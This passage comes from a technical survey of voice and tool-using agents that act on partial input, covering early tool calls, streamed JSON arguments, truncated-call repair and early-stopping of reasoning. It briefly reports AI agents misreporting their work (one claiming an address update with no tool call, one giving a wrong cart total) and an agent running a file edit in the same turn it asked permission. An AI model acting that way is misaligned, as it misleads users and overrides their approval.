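| Rewrites call 1 to look up Daniel | The harness cancels the lookup for Dana and the message that depended on it, and looks up Daniel |
| Rewrites call 2 to use Daniel's address | The harness holds the new message, because 2 is not a new highest number |
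| Pauses | This is the commit point, and the message goes out once Daniel's address arrives |

Under this rule, a mistake by either the silence detector or the model could still send the report to Dana. If the user hesitates after "Dana" for longer than the time limit, the harness marks the first piece as final. When the model pauses, both conditions hold, and the message goes out before the correction. The model could also edit in the wrong order. If it responds to "no, to Daniel" by writing call 3, a new lookup for Daniel, before it changes call 2, the harness releases the old message to Dana because 3 is a new highest number.

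### Why the gain reversed on natural speech

Hooper and colleagues first tested the system on written requests, using a speech synthesiser to time the words. The requests were web questions from HotpotQA and laptop tasks from TinyAgent, a set of personal-assistant requests such as sending messages. The text arrived three or six words at a time and contained no transcription errors. The researchers compared each model with a version that waited for the complete request. Later, 24 people recorded their own requests for the same laptop tools, producing 177 usable recordings with "um", repetitions, clarifications and changes of mind.

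| Model | Requests | Accuracy, waiting | Accuracy, acting early | Delay, waiting | Delay, acting early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI realtime | Web questions | 71.6% | 71.0% | 4.5 s | 3.6 s |
| OpenAI realtime | Laptop tasks | 54.9% | 53.2% | 7.6 s | 4.4 s |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | Laptop tasks | 65.6% | 62.1% | 4.1 s | 2.5 s |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Laptop tasks | 66.8% | 65.2% | 5.0 s | 2.5 s |
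| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | Natural speech | 22.0% | 13.6% | 9.3 s | 14.3 s |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Natural speech | 19.2% | 15.3% | 5.6 s | 9.3 s |

On the tidy requests, acting early saved a lot of time and reduced accuracy only slightly. The OpenAI model got about nine fewer laptop requests right out of 500, which could be chance. On natural speech, both small models became slower and less accurate.

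Hooper and colleagues trace the extra delay to the small models getting stuck repeating the same actions. Each repetition takes time to write. Under the commit rule, rewriting a call under its old number also postpones the commit point, and repeating it under a new number could make the same change twice.

The training probably explains much of this. Small models need special training to work from partial requests. With ordinary tool-use training, the Qwen model completed only 14.3% of laptop tasks when it had to act early, and special training raised this to 62.1%. One in ten of the special training examples contained a wrong early call that the model had to correct. But a larger model had made these errors by misjudging half-finished written requests, so the small models had little practice with people who hesitate or change their minds.

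The models that waited also did far worse on natural speech, so acting early is only part of the problem. The delays on natural speech are averages over just ten requests, so they are much less certain than the accuracy figures. Hooper and colleagues report natural-speech results only for the two small models, and a stronger model might have done better.

### Cutting reasoning short or letting it finish

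An agent that reasons during speech needs a policy for reasoning that is unfinished when more words arrive. *SHANKS* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cuts it off. The system divides speech into four-second chunks. While the user speaks one chunk, the model reasons about the earlier chunks and can call tools. When that chunk is complete, the harness stops any unfinished reasoning and starts a new round.

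The model can generate about 320 tokens in four seconds. If a tool call has long arguments, such as an identifier copied from an earlier result, the harness may cut it off halfway, and the call fails. SHANKS also can't start early on short requests. "Send the report to Dana... no, to Daniel" takes 2.9 seconds to say, so it would begin only after the user had finished.

Chiang and colleagues tested SHANKS on 500 spoken travel requests that needed an average of 5.1 tool calls. They compared it with a version that waits until the speaker finishes, and with a combination of the two that keeps the successful early calls and then reconsiders the whole request.

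| Design | Needed calls made during speech | Needed calls made in total | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0% | 86.5% | 63.2% |
| SHANKS | 56.9% | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| SHANKS, then a second pass | 57.3% | 90.0% | 62.3% |

SHANKS completed far fewer requests because it rarely retried failed calls, and a single missing call makes a request fail. The second pass almost eliminated this difference and kept much of the saving. The model wrote an average of 117 tokens between the end of speech and its answer, compared with 313 for the version that waited. These counts don't measure how long the user waits, because the test ignored the time that tools take.

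Zhang and colleagues designed Heartbeat Thinking so that new speech never interrupts reasoning. Every half second, the harness starts a new run of the model on the latest transcript, with up to two runs at once. Earlier runs continue, and each new run can read their completed reasoning and tool results. For example, if one run looks up an order number, the next can use it in a tool call. When the user stops speaking, the second model takes over with the completed work.

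For comparison, Zhang and colleagues built a version that also starts every half second but discards whatever the model has not finished by the next update. They measured coverage, the share of needed calls whose early results reached the second model in time and did not have to be repeated. On Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, a benchmark of 100 recordings by Lin and colleagues, coverage rose from 34.67% to 50.67% when the reasoning could finish. The average wait for the final answer fell from 6.90 to 4.39 seconds.

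Zhang and colleagues call the comparison version "SHANKS-style", but its half-second limit is much tighter than the four seconds in SHANKS. The experiment shows that cutting reasoning off at every update hurts performance when updates are frequent, but it doesn't compare Heartbeat Thinking with SHANKS itself.

Doing more work before the speaker finished also did not reliably improve the answers. AudioCRAG, in the table, is a set of spoken factual questions. The middle columns show how often the agent answered these questions from early searches alone.

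| Benchmark | Early work reused, cut off | Early work reused, finished | Task score, cut off | Task score, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 | 34.7% | 50.7% | 57.0% | 65.0% |
| SpeechFCEval, spoken tool requests | 33.1% | 43.7% | 68.0% | 66.9% |
| AudioCRAG | 20.1% | 62.4% | 57.2% | 55.5% |

On Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, a conventional pipeline that waited for the end of speech still completed more tasks, 75%, though its answers took 8.39 seconds.

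One reason is that an agent can make the right tool call and still use the wrong result. This happened in 4.0% of the Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 recordings. In one, a user asked for a coffee maker, and the agent added a $99.99 model to the shopping cart before it had heard the full budget of $50. It then searched again and found one for $40. It told the user it had added the cheaper one, but gave the cart total as $99.99. The second search was correct, but the first coffee maker was still in the cart. Under Hooper and colleagues' rule, the agent would have waited to change the cart until the user had mentioned the budget.

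### Searching during speech

Other designs avoid this problem by using early calls only for searches. Arora and colleagues let a speech model look up facts while the user is still asking a question, and tested two ways of choosing when to search.

The simpler method searches at fixed intervals while the user is speaking, with several searches running at once. When the user finishes, the harness compares the early queries with the final one. If an early web query found the same top five documents as the final one, the harness keeps that search and stops the later ones. It can do this before the search has finished splitting the documents into passages and ranking them, which is the slow part. This method needs no training and cut search time by 10.7%.

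In the other design, the model decides after each piece of speech whether it needs a new query. A new query cancels the old one, so only one search runs at a time, and the harness doesn't check the result at the end. This saved 20.7% of the search time on synthetic speech and 53.4% on human recordings. The saving was larger on human recordings partly because the detector leaves silence at the end of them, which gives an early search more time to run. The user's median wait on synthetic speech fell only from 5.90 to 5.32 seconds, because the model still needed about two and a half seconds to prepare its reply.

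The Red Bull mistake revealed a weakness in this second design. The model's training examples contained only correct earlier queries, so it tended to treat its last query as correct and make no further ones. Arora and colleagues fixed this by replacing the previous query with a wrong one in 10% of the training examples, which raised accuracy on written answers from 36.5% to 39.8%.

The reported rise in accuracy on spoken answers, from 11.1% to 34.2%, compares the trained system with a model that could not search at all. The same model, given similar training but allowed to search only after the question ended, reached 34.9%. Searching early saved time without making the answers noticeably better or worse.

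*Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent Through Speculative Execution* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler predictor that runs on a phone. The predictor checks the transcript after the first six words, after every five further words, and at pauses of 0.3 seconds. It splits the text at words such as "and" and "then", matches each part to one of 12 topics, such as weather, and starts a web search. When the user finishes, the harness puts the results straight into the language model's prompt.

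The median wait fell from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds. The slowest 1% of replies improved more, from at least 19.76 seconds to at least 15.10. Putting results into the prompt, on its own, lowered the median only to 5.72 seconds. The median fell to 4.60 only when the harness also reused early results for searches that the model requested later. The model made such requests in only 13% of cases, so differences in network speed between the runs may account for part of the drop.

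Jung and colleagues also wrote 24 difficult requests in which the user corrects, retracts or changes something. The phone started 21 early searches on these requests, and all 21 were useless. Because the predictor can only search, it didn't change any alarms or calendar entries. The only harm was the extra network traffic and whatever the searches revealed to an outside company.

### How deployed voice systems handle corrections

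Lin and colleagues tested six voice systems available in early 2026. Five process speech directly. The sixth is a conventional pipeline that transcribes the speech with OpenAI's Whisper, passes the text to GPT-4o and reads out the reply. A task counts as complete only if the system calls exactly the expected tools with the right arguments.

| System | Rate of tool calls before the end of speech | Tasks completed, all recordings | Tasks completed, self-corrections |
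|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 10.8% | 60% | 58.8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 16.9% | 54% | 35.3% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 17.9% | 49% | 47.1% |
| Ultravox | 23.2% | 41% | 35.3% |
| Grok | 41.6% | 43% | 29.4% |
| Conventional pipeline | Not reported | 45% | 17.6% |

Of the five speech systems, the one with the lowest rate of early tool calls handled corrections best, and the one with the highest rate handled them worst. This fits the idea that early calls commit a system to details too soon, but the evidence is thin. The scores in the last column are all multiples of 1/17, which suggests that they come from 17 recordings, each worth about six percentage points. The scoring is also strict. A system that searched for flights to Rome, heard the correction and then searched for Milan would fail for making an extra call, even though the first search did no harm.

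The recording about Rome and Milan shows that timing is only part of the explanation, because an agent that waits can still act on outdated words if one of its components stops processing speech too early. Grok and Gemini Live 3.1 both called a tool more than two seconds before the traveller finished and got the details wrong. Ultravox called its tool 0.18 seconds before the end, after the traveller had corrected both the city and the date, and got the details right. The conventional pipeline waited until 1.79 seconds after the end but still searched for Rome, because Whisper had finalised its transcript before the correction arrived.

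Newer scores are somewhat higher. Hu and colleagues ran the same benchmark later in 2026 and measured 61% for GPT-Realtime and 65% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which received each recording as a complete turn. Zhang and colleagues report 75% for a conventional pipeline, but they used a different judging model, so their score is not directly comparable. Neither team gives a separate completion rate for self-corrections, so it is unclear whether these have become easier.

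Hu and colleagues' own system speaks early but delays its tool calls. When its speech model detects that a request needs a tool, it says something like "Let me pull that up". This gives the transcription time to finish before a larger text model receives the request and calls the tools. On a set of customer-service tasks, the user heard the holding phrase after 0.72 seconds and the real answer after a median of 3.14 seconds. With the same text model, the system completed 48% of the Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 tasks. It spoke over the user in 51% of recordings, often with a phrase like "Okay, I am here" during a pause, but it kept listening, so the later tool call was usually still based on the whole request.

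Speaking too soon and calling tools too soon are separate faults. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Ultravox interrupted users in 47.9% of turns but made fewer early tool calls than Grok, which interrupted in 25.5%. Gemini Live 3.1 said nothing in 22 of the 100 recordings but still called tools in 86% of those 22. A user who hears no reply might repeat the request, and the agent might then carry it out twice.

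Some agents interrupt on purpose. Chiang and colleagues also trained SHANKS as a tutor that interrupts students when they make a mistake in a maths problem. It interrupted 84.8% of the wrong solutions, on average about five seconds after the first error, but also 30.6% of the correct ones. An agent can apologise for interrupting a correct solution, but it has already broken the student's concentration.

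Many failures of voice agents have little to do with acting early. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks with simulated callers. The systems completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in writing. OpenAI's voice system was the quickest to react, but it ignored only 6% of the coughs, "mm-hmm"s and remarks to other people that needed no response.

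Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed conversations and attributed 77 of the failures to the agent. Reasoning errors caused 29 of these and transcription errors 26. Many calls failed at the identity check because the agent misheard a name or e-mail address, even when the caller spelled it out. In another 12 failures, the agent made something up. In one of them, it told a customer that it had updated a shipping address, but it had not called any tool.

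## Running tool calls from unfinished model output

After the model has decided on a tool call, it still has to write it. *SimpleTool* (2026) gives the total time as

$$T = T_p + N \cdot T_d$$

where T_p is the time the model needs to read its prompt, N is the number of tokens it writes, and T_d is the time per token. At 50 tokens a second, a 40-token call to a mail tool takes 0.8 seconds to write. A call that contains a 2,000-token file takes 40 seconds.

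SimpleTool shortens this wait without running anything early. The model generates the tool's name and up to six arguments at the same time, because it can usually work out each argument from the prompt alone. Generation time then depends mainly on the longest part instead of their combined length. This helps little when one argument is a whole file or script.

*Conveyor* (2024) instead starts the tool while the model is still writing. In its example, the model writes a 13-line Python script that produces an image. Conveyor runs lines 1 to 12 as they arrive, so only the last line remains when the model finishes. One risk is that a syntax error in line 13 appears after the first 12 lines have already run, and any files they changed stay changed. Python normally reads a whole script before running any of it, so the error would have stopped those lines from running.

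### When a call is complete

Most harnesses wait for at least the whole call. Its arguments usually arrive as JSON, a text format that puts named values between braces. Here is a constructed example of the mail call to Daniel:

| Received so far | What the harness can conclude |
|---|---|
| `{"to": "dan` | The recipient is incomplete |
| `{"to": "daniel@example.com"` | The recipient is complete, but other arguments may follow |
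| `{"to": "daniel@example.com", "file": "report.pdf"}` | The text is valid JSON |
| The marker that closes the call | The model has finished this call |
| The reason the model stopped | The whole response ended normally, or something cut it off |

Before the harness sends the message, three things should be true:

1. The call is closed.
2. Its arguments are valid.
3. The response ended normally.

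A tool call's arguments are valid if they are well-formed JSON and fit the tool's schema, which lists the accepted arguments, their types and which are required. A call can meet both conditions and still lack an optional argument that the model was about to write.

LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building agents, handles the first test with a function called *finalize_tool_call_chunk*. The function tries to parse the joined fragments as JSON. If that fails, it labels the call invalid and keeps the raw text for a developer to inspect. It treats empty text as a call with no arguments, which is right for a tool that needs none. But the text is also empty if the connection drops after the tool's name and before the first argument. Checking the call against the schema catches this error only if the tool requires at least one argument.

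### Fine-grained tool streaming

Claude's standard streaming buffers and validates each tool argument before sending it, so when an argument is a long document, the harness receives none of it until the model has written all of it. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* describes an option that skips this buffering and validation, so the text arrives as the model writes it. Anthropic introduced the option in beta in 2025. It now works with all Claude models, and developers can turn it on for individual tools.

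In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a long poem in a file called poem.txt. With the option on, the title and first lines appear while the model is still writing the later verses. The option doesn't make the model write faster, so a harness that waits for the complete call can start the tool only slightly sooner, if at all. The main benefit is that the harness can show the text to the user or prepare for the call before it is complete.

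The cost is that the finished text might not be valid JSON. Anthropic already warned developers about this in the 2025 version of the documentation. The current version sets out what to do:

- Join and read the fragments as in standard streaming, leaving out the empty braces in the opening event, which are only a placeholder.
- If the text is not valid JSON, don't run the tool. Return the raw text to the model under the label "INVALID_JSON" and mark the result as an error.
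- Check why the model stopped. If it reached its length limit partway through an argument, either retry with a higher limit or repair the partial input.

Repairing the input is the riskiest of these steps, because the repaired call may be valid without being the one the model intended.

According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, a harness still receives the end-of-message marker after an interruption or a lost connection. If a tool call was open at the time, its own closing marker never arrives, and the harness should treat the arguments as incomplete. The event that normally carries the reason for stopping can be missing too. A harness that took the end-of-message marker as proof that every call was complete could therefore run a call with incomplete arguments.

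### Starting a call while the message continues

Some harnesses start a tool as soon as its call is complete, even if the model is still writing the rest of the response. One is the AI SDK, an open-source toolkit from the web-hosting company Vercel. According to its documentation, a tool runs automatically only if the developer has supplied a function for it.

In version 6, the source code handles a completed call in this order:

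1. Read the arguments and check them. If they are invalid, record an error and stop.
2. Find the tool, and check whether this call needs the user's approval. If it does, send an approval request instead of running the tool.
3. Start the tool, and go on reading the model's output without waiting for the tool to finish.
4. When the reason for stopping arrives, store it, and pass it on after all the tools have finished.

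According to a comment in the code, the third step is there so that a slow tool does not hold up the next piece of output. Each tool also receives a signal that can tell it to abort, but aborting cannot undo anything the tool has already done.

If the harness runs each tool call as soon as it is complete, it may act on a response that later fails. Suppose the model uses two calls in one response to replace last week's backup, the first to delete it and the second to create a new one. The first call is complete and valid, so the harness deletes the old backup. The response then reaches its length limit in the middle of the second call, leaving the user with no backup.

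In August 2026, Vercel's *ai@7.0.70* stopped executing tools automatically when a model call ends with an "unsafe finish reason", which presumably includes a length limit, an error or a content filter. With a streamed response, a harness can follow such a rule only by holding each tool call until the response ends, so it loses the time it would save by running tools early.

### A prefix that is already valid

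If a provider's stream doesn't clearly mark where a call ends, the harness needs another way to detect the end. Several parts of the AI SDK checked the text after every fragment and treated the call as finished once the text was valid JSON.

In March 2026, the Vercel developer gr2m reported in *fix(security): prevent streaming tool calls from finalizing on parsable partial JSON* that this test could cause the harness to run a call before all its arguments had arrived. The report covered five of the SDK's connections to model providers, including those for OpenAI, Groq and DeepSeek. In its example, the model writes a search for "test" with a limit of 10 results, and the harness runs the search before receiving the limit. The fix made the harness wait until the stream had ended, but left the connection to Anthropic unchanged because Anthropic marks the end of each call.

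A reviewer pointed out that the example was wrong. Before the limit arrives, the text is `{"query": "test"`, which is not valid JSON because the brace is still open. A JSON object's last character is its closing brace, so cutting the object short can never produce another valid one. To make the old code fail, the test in gr2m's fix used malformed text with an extra brace in the middle.

Vercel seems to have withdrawn the fix almost at once. The release notes for *@ai-sdk/groq@4.0.0-beta.2* list the fix and, directly below it, "revert incorrect fix". A bot had proposed copying the fix to the stable version of the AI SDK, but the changelog for *@ai-sdk/openai* has no entry for it.

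Running tool calls from unfinished output is dangerous in a narrower set of cases. The following hypothetical examples show what would happen if a harness ran a call as soon as its text was valid JSON.

| What the model intends | First fragment | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "test", with at most 10 results | `{"query": "test"` | Waits, because the brace is open |
| Cancel order 17, using a tool whose only input is a bare number | `1` | Cancels order 1 |
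| Delete drafts older than 30 days, using a tool whose age limit is optional | `{}`, sent as a placeholder | Deletes all drafts |

The second case should be rare, because most tools take a JSON object instead of a bare number. The third is more plausible, because some streams begin with empty braces. A harness that treats these as the real arguments gets a call that is valid JSON and fits the schema. Waiting for the end of the call prevents both errors.

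### Truncated text repaired into a different call

A model that reaches its length limit stops in the middle of whatever it is writing. If it was writing a tool call, the text is usually not valid JSON, and a strict harness rejects it. Some harnesses instead pass the text to a repair program, which adds the missing quotation marks and braces. This is useful for small punctuation mistakes, but with truncated text it produces a well-formed call with part of its content missing.

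In *fix: detect and protect against truncated tool call output*, the developer sundapeng (2026) describes this happening in Qwen Code, a coding agent for Alibaba's Qwen models. When the model tried to write a very long file, the repair step closed the unfinished text, and the agent saved the incomplete file without warning. In other cases, the truncated call failed its checks, but the error message did not mention the length limit. The model then sent the same oversized call again and could keep doing so indefinitely.

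The harness checked for the length limit, but some providers reported that the model had stopped normally when it was cut off at the limit. A toolkit can also change the reported reason. According to the changelog of the AI SDK's OpenAI package, failed responses with no stated reason were labelled "other" until a later version changed the label to "error". Before that change, a harness that blocked tool calls only after an "error" would have allowed the calls in these responses.

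The fix for Qwen Code works in four steps:

1. While the text arrives, the harness keeps track of open braces and quotation marks. If any are still open at the end, the call is incomplete, whatever the provider reports.
2. The harness replaces a false report of a normal stop with one that says the response reached its length limit.
3. It marks every waiting call in that response as truncated.
4. It rejects any marked call that would write or edit a file, and tells the model what went wrong so that it can split the content into smaller pieces.

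The third step also covers calls that the model completed before the cut. This protects against cases like the deleted backup, at least for calls that edit files. However, a cut between two calls leaves all the braces matched, so if the provider also reports a normal stop, the harness has no sign that a second call is missing.

It is too optimistic to say, as sundapeng does, that Anthropic's models don't need this protection because their interface never passes on truncated calls. Anthropic itself warns that a response can stop partway through an argument and tells developers to check for this.

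### A complete call issued too soon

A model can also make a complete, valid call too early. In *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes this happening with Gemini 3.1 Pro in Antigravity, Google's coding editor. The agent proposed a change to the user's code and asked, "Shall I proceed?", but in the same turn it called the tool that replaces a file's contents. The edit began while the user was still reading the proposal.

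The user reports that the agent's visible reasoning contained the words "Awaiting User Confirmation" just before the edit. When asked about this, the agent replied that it had put its explanation and its action in one message, and that the system runs tool calls as soon as the model generates them.

This is one user's report, and the agent's explanation of its own behavior does not establish the cause. A model writes such an explanation from the conversation and may have no information about how the harness runs its calls. The explanation is plausible, since version 6 of the AI SDK does start tools this way, but other causes would look the same to the user. For example, the editor's settings might have allowed edits without approval. The model also wrote the words "Awaiting User Confirmation" itself, so they don't show that the software had paused.

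If the report is accurate, checking the call more carefully would not have helped, because the call was apparently complete, its arguments worked, and the response may well have ended normally. Waiting for the end of the response would only have delayed the edit slightly. The user asked Google to stop the model's output whenever a tool call is waiting, or to end the turn after a request for confirmation, before any tool can run. With either change, the software would enforce the pause, so it would no longer depend on the model stopping after its own question.

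### A rule for safe execution and its cost

These failures suggest a rule for tools that change something. The harness should wait for the call's closing marker, read the raw arguments without repairing them, and check them against the schema. It should then wait until the response has ended for a normal reason before running the call, and treat a missing or unfamiliar reason as abnormal. If the action needs the user's permission, the harness should also wait for the user's answer. Tools that only read can usually start as soon as their call is complete and valid, because a mistaken search does little harm.

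The extra delay depends on how much the model writes after the call. Let e be the time when the response ends, c_i the time when call i is complete, and s_i the time its tool takes. If each tool starts as soon as its call is complete, and the tools can run side by side, all the results are ready at

$$\max\left(e,\; \max_i (c_i + s_i)\right)$$

If the harness holds every call until the end, they are ready at

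$$e + \max_i s_i$$

For example, suppose a model writes three 40-token calls at 50 tokens a second. The calls are complete after 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 seconds, and the response ends with the third. If the first tool takes five seconds and the others take one second each, starting each tool as soon as its call is complete takes 5.8 seconds in total, while starting all three when the response ends takes 7.4. If the slow tool comes last, both methods take 7.4 seconds.

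Holding tool calls until the response ends adds a delay of at most the time between when the model finishes writing the slowest tool's call and when it finishes the response. When a response contains one call and ends with it, the delay is close to zero. This is probably the usual case for coding agents, since Yu and colleagues found more than one call in fewer than a tenth of turns. The delay is longer in a system like Conveyor, which could otherwise run a long script while the model writes it.

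### Partial files and partial commands

An agent can often recover from writing part of a file. The harness can identify which file the call affects, so it can keep the old version, and a second call with the full content replaces the partial file. The harness can also write the incoming text to a temporary file and replace the real file only when the call is complete. Recovery is harder if the harness has overwritten the only copy, or if another program has already read the partial file. For example, a web server that reloads its settings whenever they change might read a partial settings file and stop working within a second.

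A partial shell command is more dangerous because it is often a valid command that does something else. For example, a model might be writing `rm -r reports/old`, which deletes a folder of old reports. If the text stops after `rm -r reports`, a repair program can add the missing quotation mark and brace, and the resulting command deletes every report. Running the full command afterwards doesn't bring them back. A command can also send data to another computer or start other programs, so it may be unclear what the harness would have to undo.

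The Qwen Code fix rejects truncated calls only for tools that write or edit files. sundapeng argues that other tools "fail safely at worst". That is true of reading a file, but a truncated shell command could still run unless another safeguard, such as an approval prompt, stopped it.

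## Stopping reasoning early, and acting while the world moves on

In many of the designs described so far, a slower process later confirms or replaces an early guess. Even in the Linux tuning test, a bad setting lasted only until the slower model's next decision. An agent can also stop reasoning early and act on whatever conclusion it has reached, with nothing checking the action afterwards. The usual reason is to save time and tokens. For robots and game-playing agents, another reason is that the situation can change while they are still reasoning.

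### How a model can stop reasoning early

A reasoning model writes its reasoning first, then a marker that ends it, then the answer. The harness can insert that marker early and so force an answer. The difficulty is choosing the moment. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, describe a method called DEER that needs no extra training:

1. The model reasons until it writes "Wait", a word that often marks a change of approach.
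2. The harness replaces this word with a request for the final answer, and the model writes a provisional one.
3. The harness calculates the model's confidence in the provisional answer.
4. If the confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.95, the harness ends the reasoning and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise the harness removes the provisional answer and the model goes on reasoning.

At each position in a text, a model gives every possible next token a probability. DEER takes the highest probability at each position of the provisional answer and averages them:

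$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \max_{v}\, p_t(v)$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the provisional answer, and p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t. The formula measures how much probability the model assigns to the tokens it wrote, which is only indirect evidence that the answer is right.

On one problem about infinite sums, the model had the right answer after its first stretch of reasoning. DEER stopped it there, and the whole response took 1,037 tokens instead of more than 5,000. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, Yang and colleagues found that about 75% had some point at which stopping gave the right answer, and for 36.7% that point came in the first half of the reasoning. But they had to know the right answers to find these points.

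### Tokens saved and answers lost

In the first tests, DEER shortened the reasoning of four models by 31% to 43% and raised their accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to 11 models and 10 benchmarks, where DEER shortened reasoning by 19.1% to 80.1% and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%.

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, got less favourable results for DEER when they ran it themselves and counted the tokens in its provisional answers. They compared it with their own method, PUMA, which uses a small model to detect when a reasoning step repeats the one before and asks for a provisional answer only then. PUMA normally stops if the model's confidence is above 0.98 and the answer is the same at the next repetition. The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics and science questions.

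| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, DEER | Tokens, DEER | Accuracy, PUMA | Tokens, PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 58.0% | 57.9% | −21.5% | 60.2% | −35.6% |
| Llama Nemotron, 8 billion | 64.3% | 61.2% | +30.7% | 64.7% | −20.1% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.7% | 81.3% | −22.4% | 82.5% | −28.2% |

DEER increased the Nemotron model's token use because it repeatedly prompted the model for provisional answers and rejected them. On one set of science questions, the model used more than four times as many tokens as it did with full reasoning.

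The gains in accuracy also shrank, probably because the comparison was fairer. With full reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 26.7% of the competition problems in Yang and colleagues' first tests and 50.0% in Min and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues always took the most likely next token, while Min and colleagues used the random sampling that the model's developers recommend. One of Yang and colleagues' examples shows a model checking its work in an endless loop without answering, and any method that stops such a loop raises the score.

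Agreement between successive provisional answers is a poor signal for stopping by itself. Stopping as soon as they agreed cut the Qwen3 model's tokens by 90.9%, but its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. Confidence can also mislead. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially when they are wrong. Its method instead asks the model whether its reasoning so far is sufficient, with reported savings of 28.9% to 34.9% on Qwen3 models and little loss of accuracy. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Razaviyayn and Feizi, 2026) tracks how confidence changes over time and saves 25% to 50%. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a lower threshold, at which the model stops working on a problem it seems unable to solve.

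Stopping early probably can't improve accuracy much. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, calculated the effect of an ideal rule that uses the right answers to stop each run at its best point. On mathematics problems, this rule raised accuracy by 1.8 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.5 points for one with 7 billion, while using 39% fewer tokens. They also tested 44 practical versions of published and new rules on the smaller model. All the rules that saved tokens lowered accuracy, by between 0.9 and 45.5 points.

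Claims that long reasoning harms answers often rest on a misleading average. Easy problems finish early, so the runs still going are mostly on hard ones. Among the smaller model's unfinished runs, accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that the change in the mix of problems lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, while improvement in the runs that continued raised it by 8.5.

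### Stopping early in tasks with many steps

If a model stops reasoning too early on a single question, only that answer is affected, but if an agent does so during a task, every later step can change too. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested a method called StreamStop on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks.

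After every 16 tokens of reasoning, a small model reads the text so far and a trained classifier decides whether to stop. If the classifier decides to stop, the main model chooses an action from the unfinished reasoning and the agent carries it out. To train the classifier, Oh and Lee cut recorded reasoning at many points and checked whether the model would already have chosen the same action as at the end. The classifier is rewarded for stopping where the actions match, and the reward shrinks with every additional 16 tokens.

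The table shows results for Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters.

| Method | WebShop tasks completed | Reasoning tokens per task | ScienceWorld tasks completed | Reasoning tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 43.0% | 5,945 | 52.1% | 45,380 |
| No reasoning | 13.2% | 0 | 32.0% | 0 |
| Fixed token limit | 39.0% | 3,348 | 49.0% | 14,628 |
| Stop when provisional actions agree | 31.7% | 2,082 | 48.1% | 17,868 |
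| StreamStop | 42.8% | 3,464 | 49.2% | 21,665 |

On WebShop, StreamStop saved 42% of the tokens with almost no loss in performance, and it did better than a fixed limit that used about as many tokens. On ScienceWorld, the fixed limit performed just as well with fewer tokens, so a learned rule is not always worth using.

In one WebShop example, the agent had to find red and black women's pumps in size 8, but had opened a page for booties. Early in its reasoning, it considered selecting size 8. Later it noticed that the shoes were probably wrong and decided to return to the search. StreamStop let the reasoning continue until this decision, while three simpler rules stopped it earlier, and the agent selected the size. A customer can easily change a selected size, but the same mistake one page later would mean buying the wrong shoes.

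The late part of an agent's reasoning often contains this kind of check. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that when agents reason more on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the activity that increases most is checking whether results match expectations. In customer service tasks, it is retrieving information. Stopping early may therefore remove the steps that would have caught a mistake.

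Reasoning less at each step also doesn't guarantee that a run will use fewer tokens, because the agent may need more steps. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gave agents five tasks in a row. When the environment changed during the run, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished all five tasks 10% of the time at its lowest level of reasoning and 90% at its highest, using nearly the same number of tokens per solved task. Claude Sonnet 5 used the most tokens per solved task at its lowest level. *DeepTool* (2026) found that a very small reasoning budget before each tool call can be worse than none, because the model has to act on an incomplete plan.

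An agent can also stop early by giving up. *BAGEN* (2026) ended a run whenever the model predicted that it could not succeed. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points because some of the abandoned runs would have succeeded.

### What an average can hide

An agent can make new errors even if its success rate stays the same. In Yang and colleagues' first tests, DEER raised one model's average accuracy over four benchmarks by 1.7 points, but on one of them, a competition with 40 problems, the model solved 31 instead of 33. Gains and losses cancel out on an exam, but if an agent sends 20 payments to the wrong person, handling 20 more refunds correctly does not make up for it.

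Suppose that stopping early saves an amount s on each decision, and that with probability q it turns a right action into a wrong one, which costs L. If it prevents no other errors, stopping early is worthwhile only when

$$q < \frac{s}{L}$$

If stopping early saves one cent of computing and a misdirected payment costs $50 to put right, the chance of that error, q, must be below 1 in 5,000 for the saving to be worthwhile. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 decisions without any such error. Oh and Lee's shopping test has 200 tasks with about eight decisions each, which is enough to compare average success but far too few to rule out a rare, expensive mistake. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which describes another stopping method, warns of premature conclusions where wrong outputs have serious consequences.

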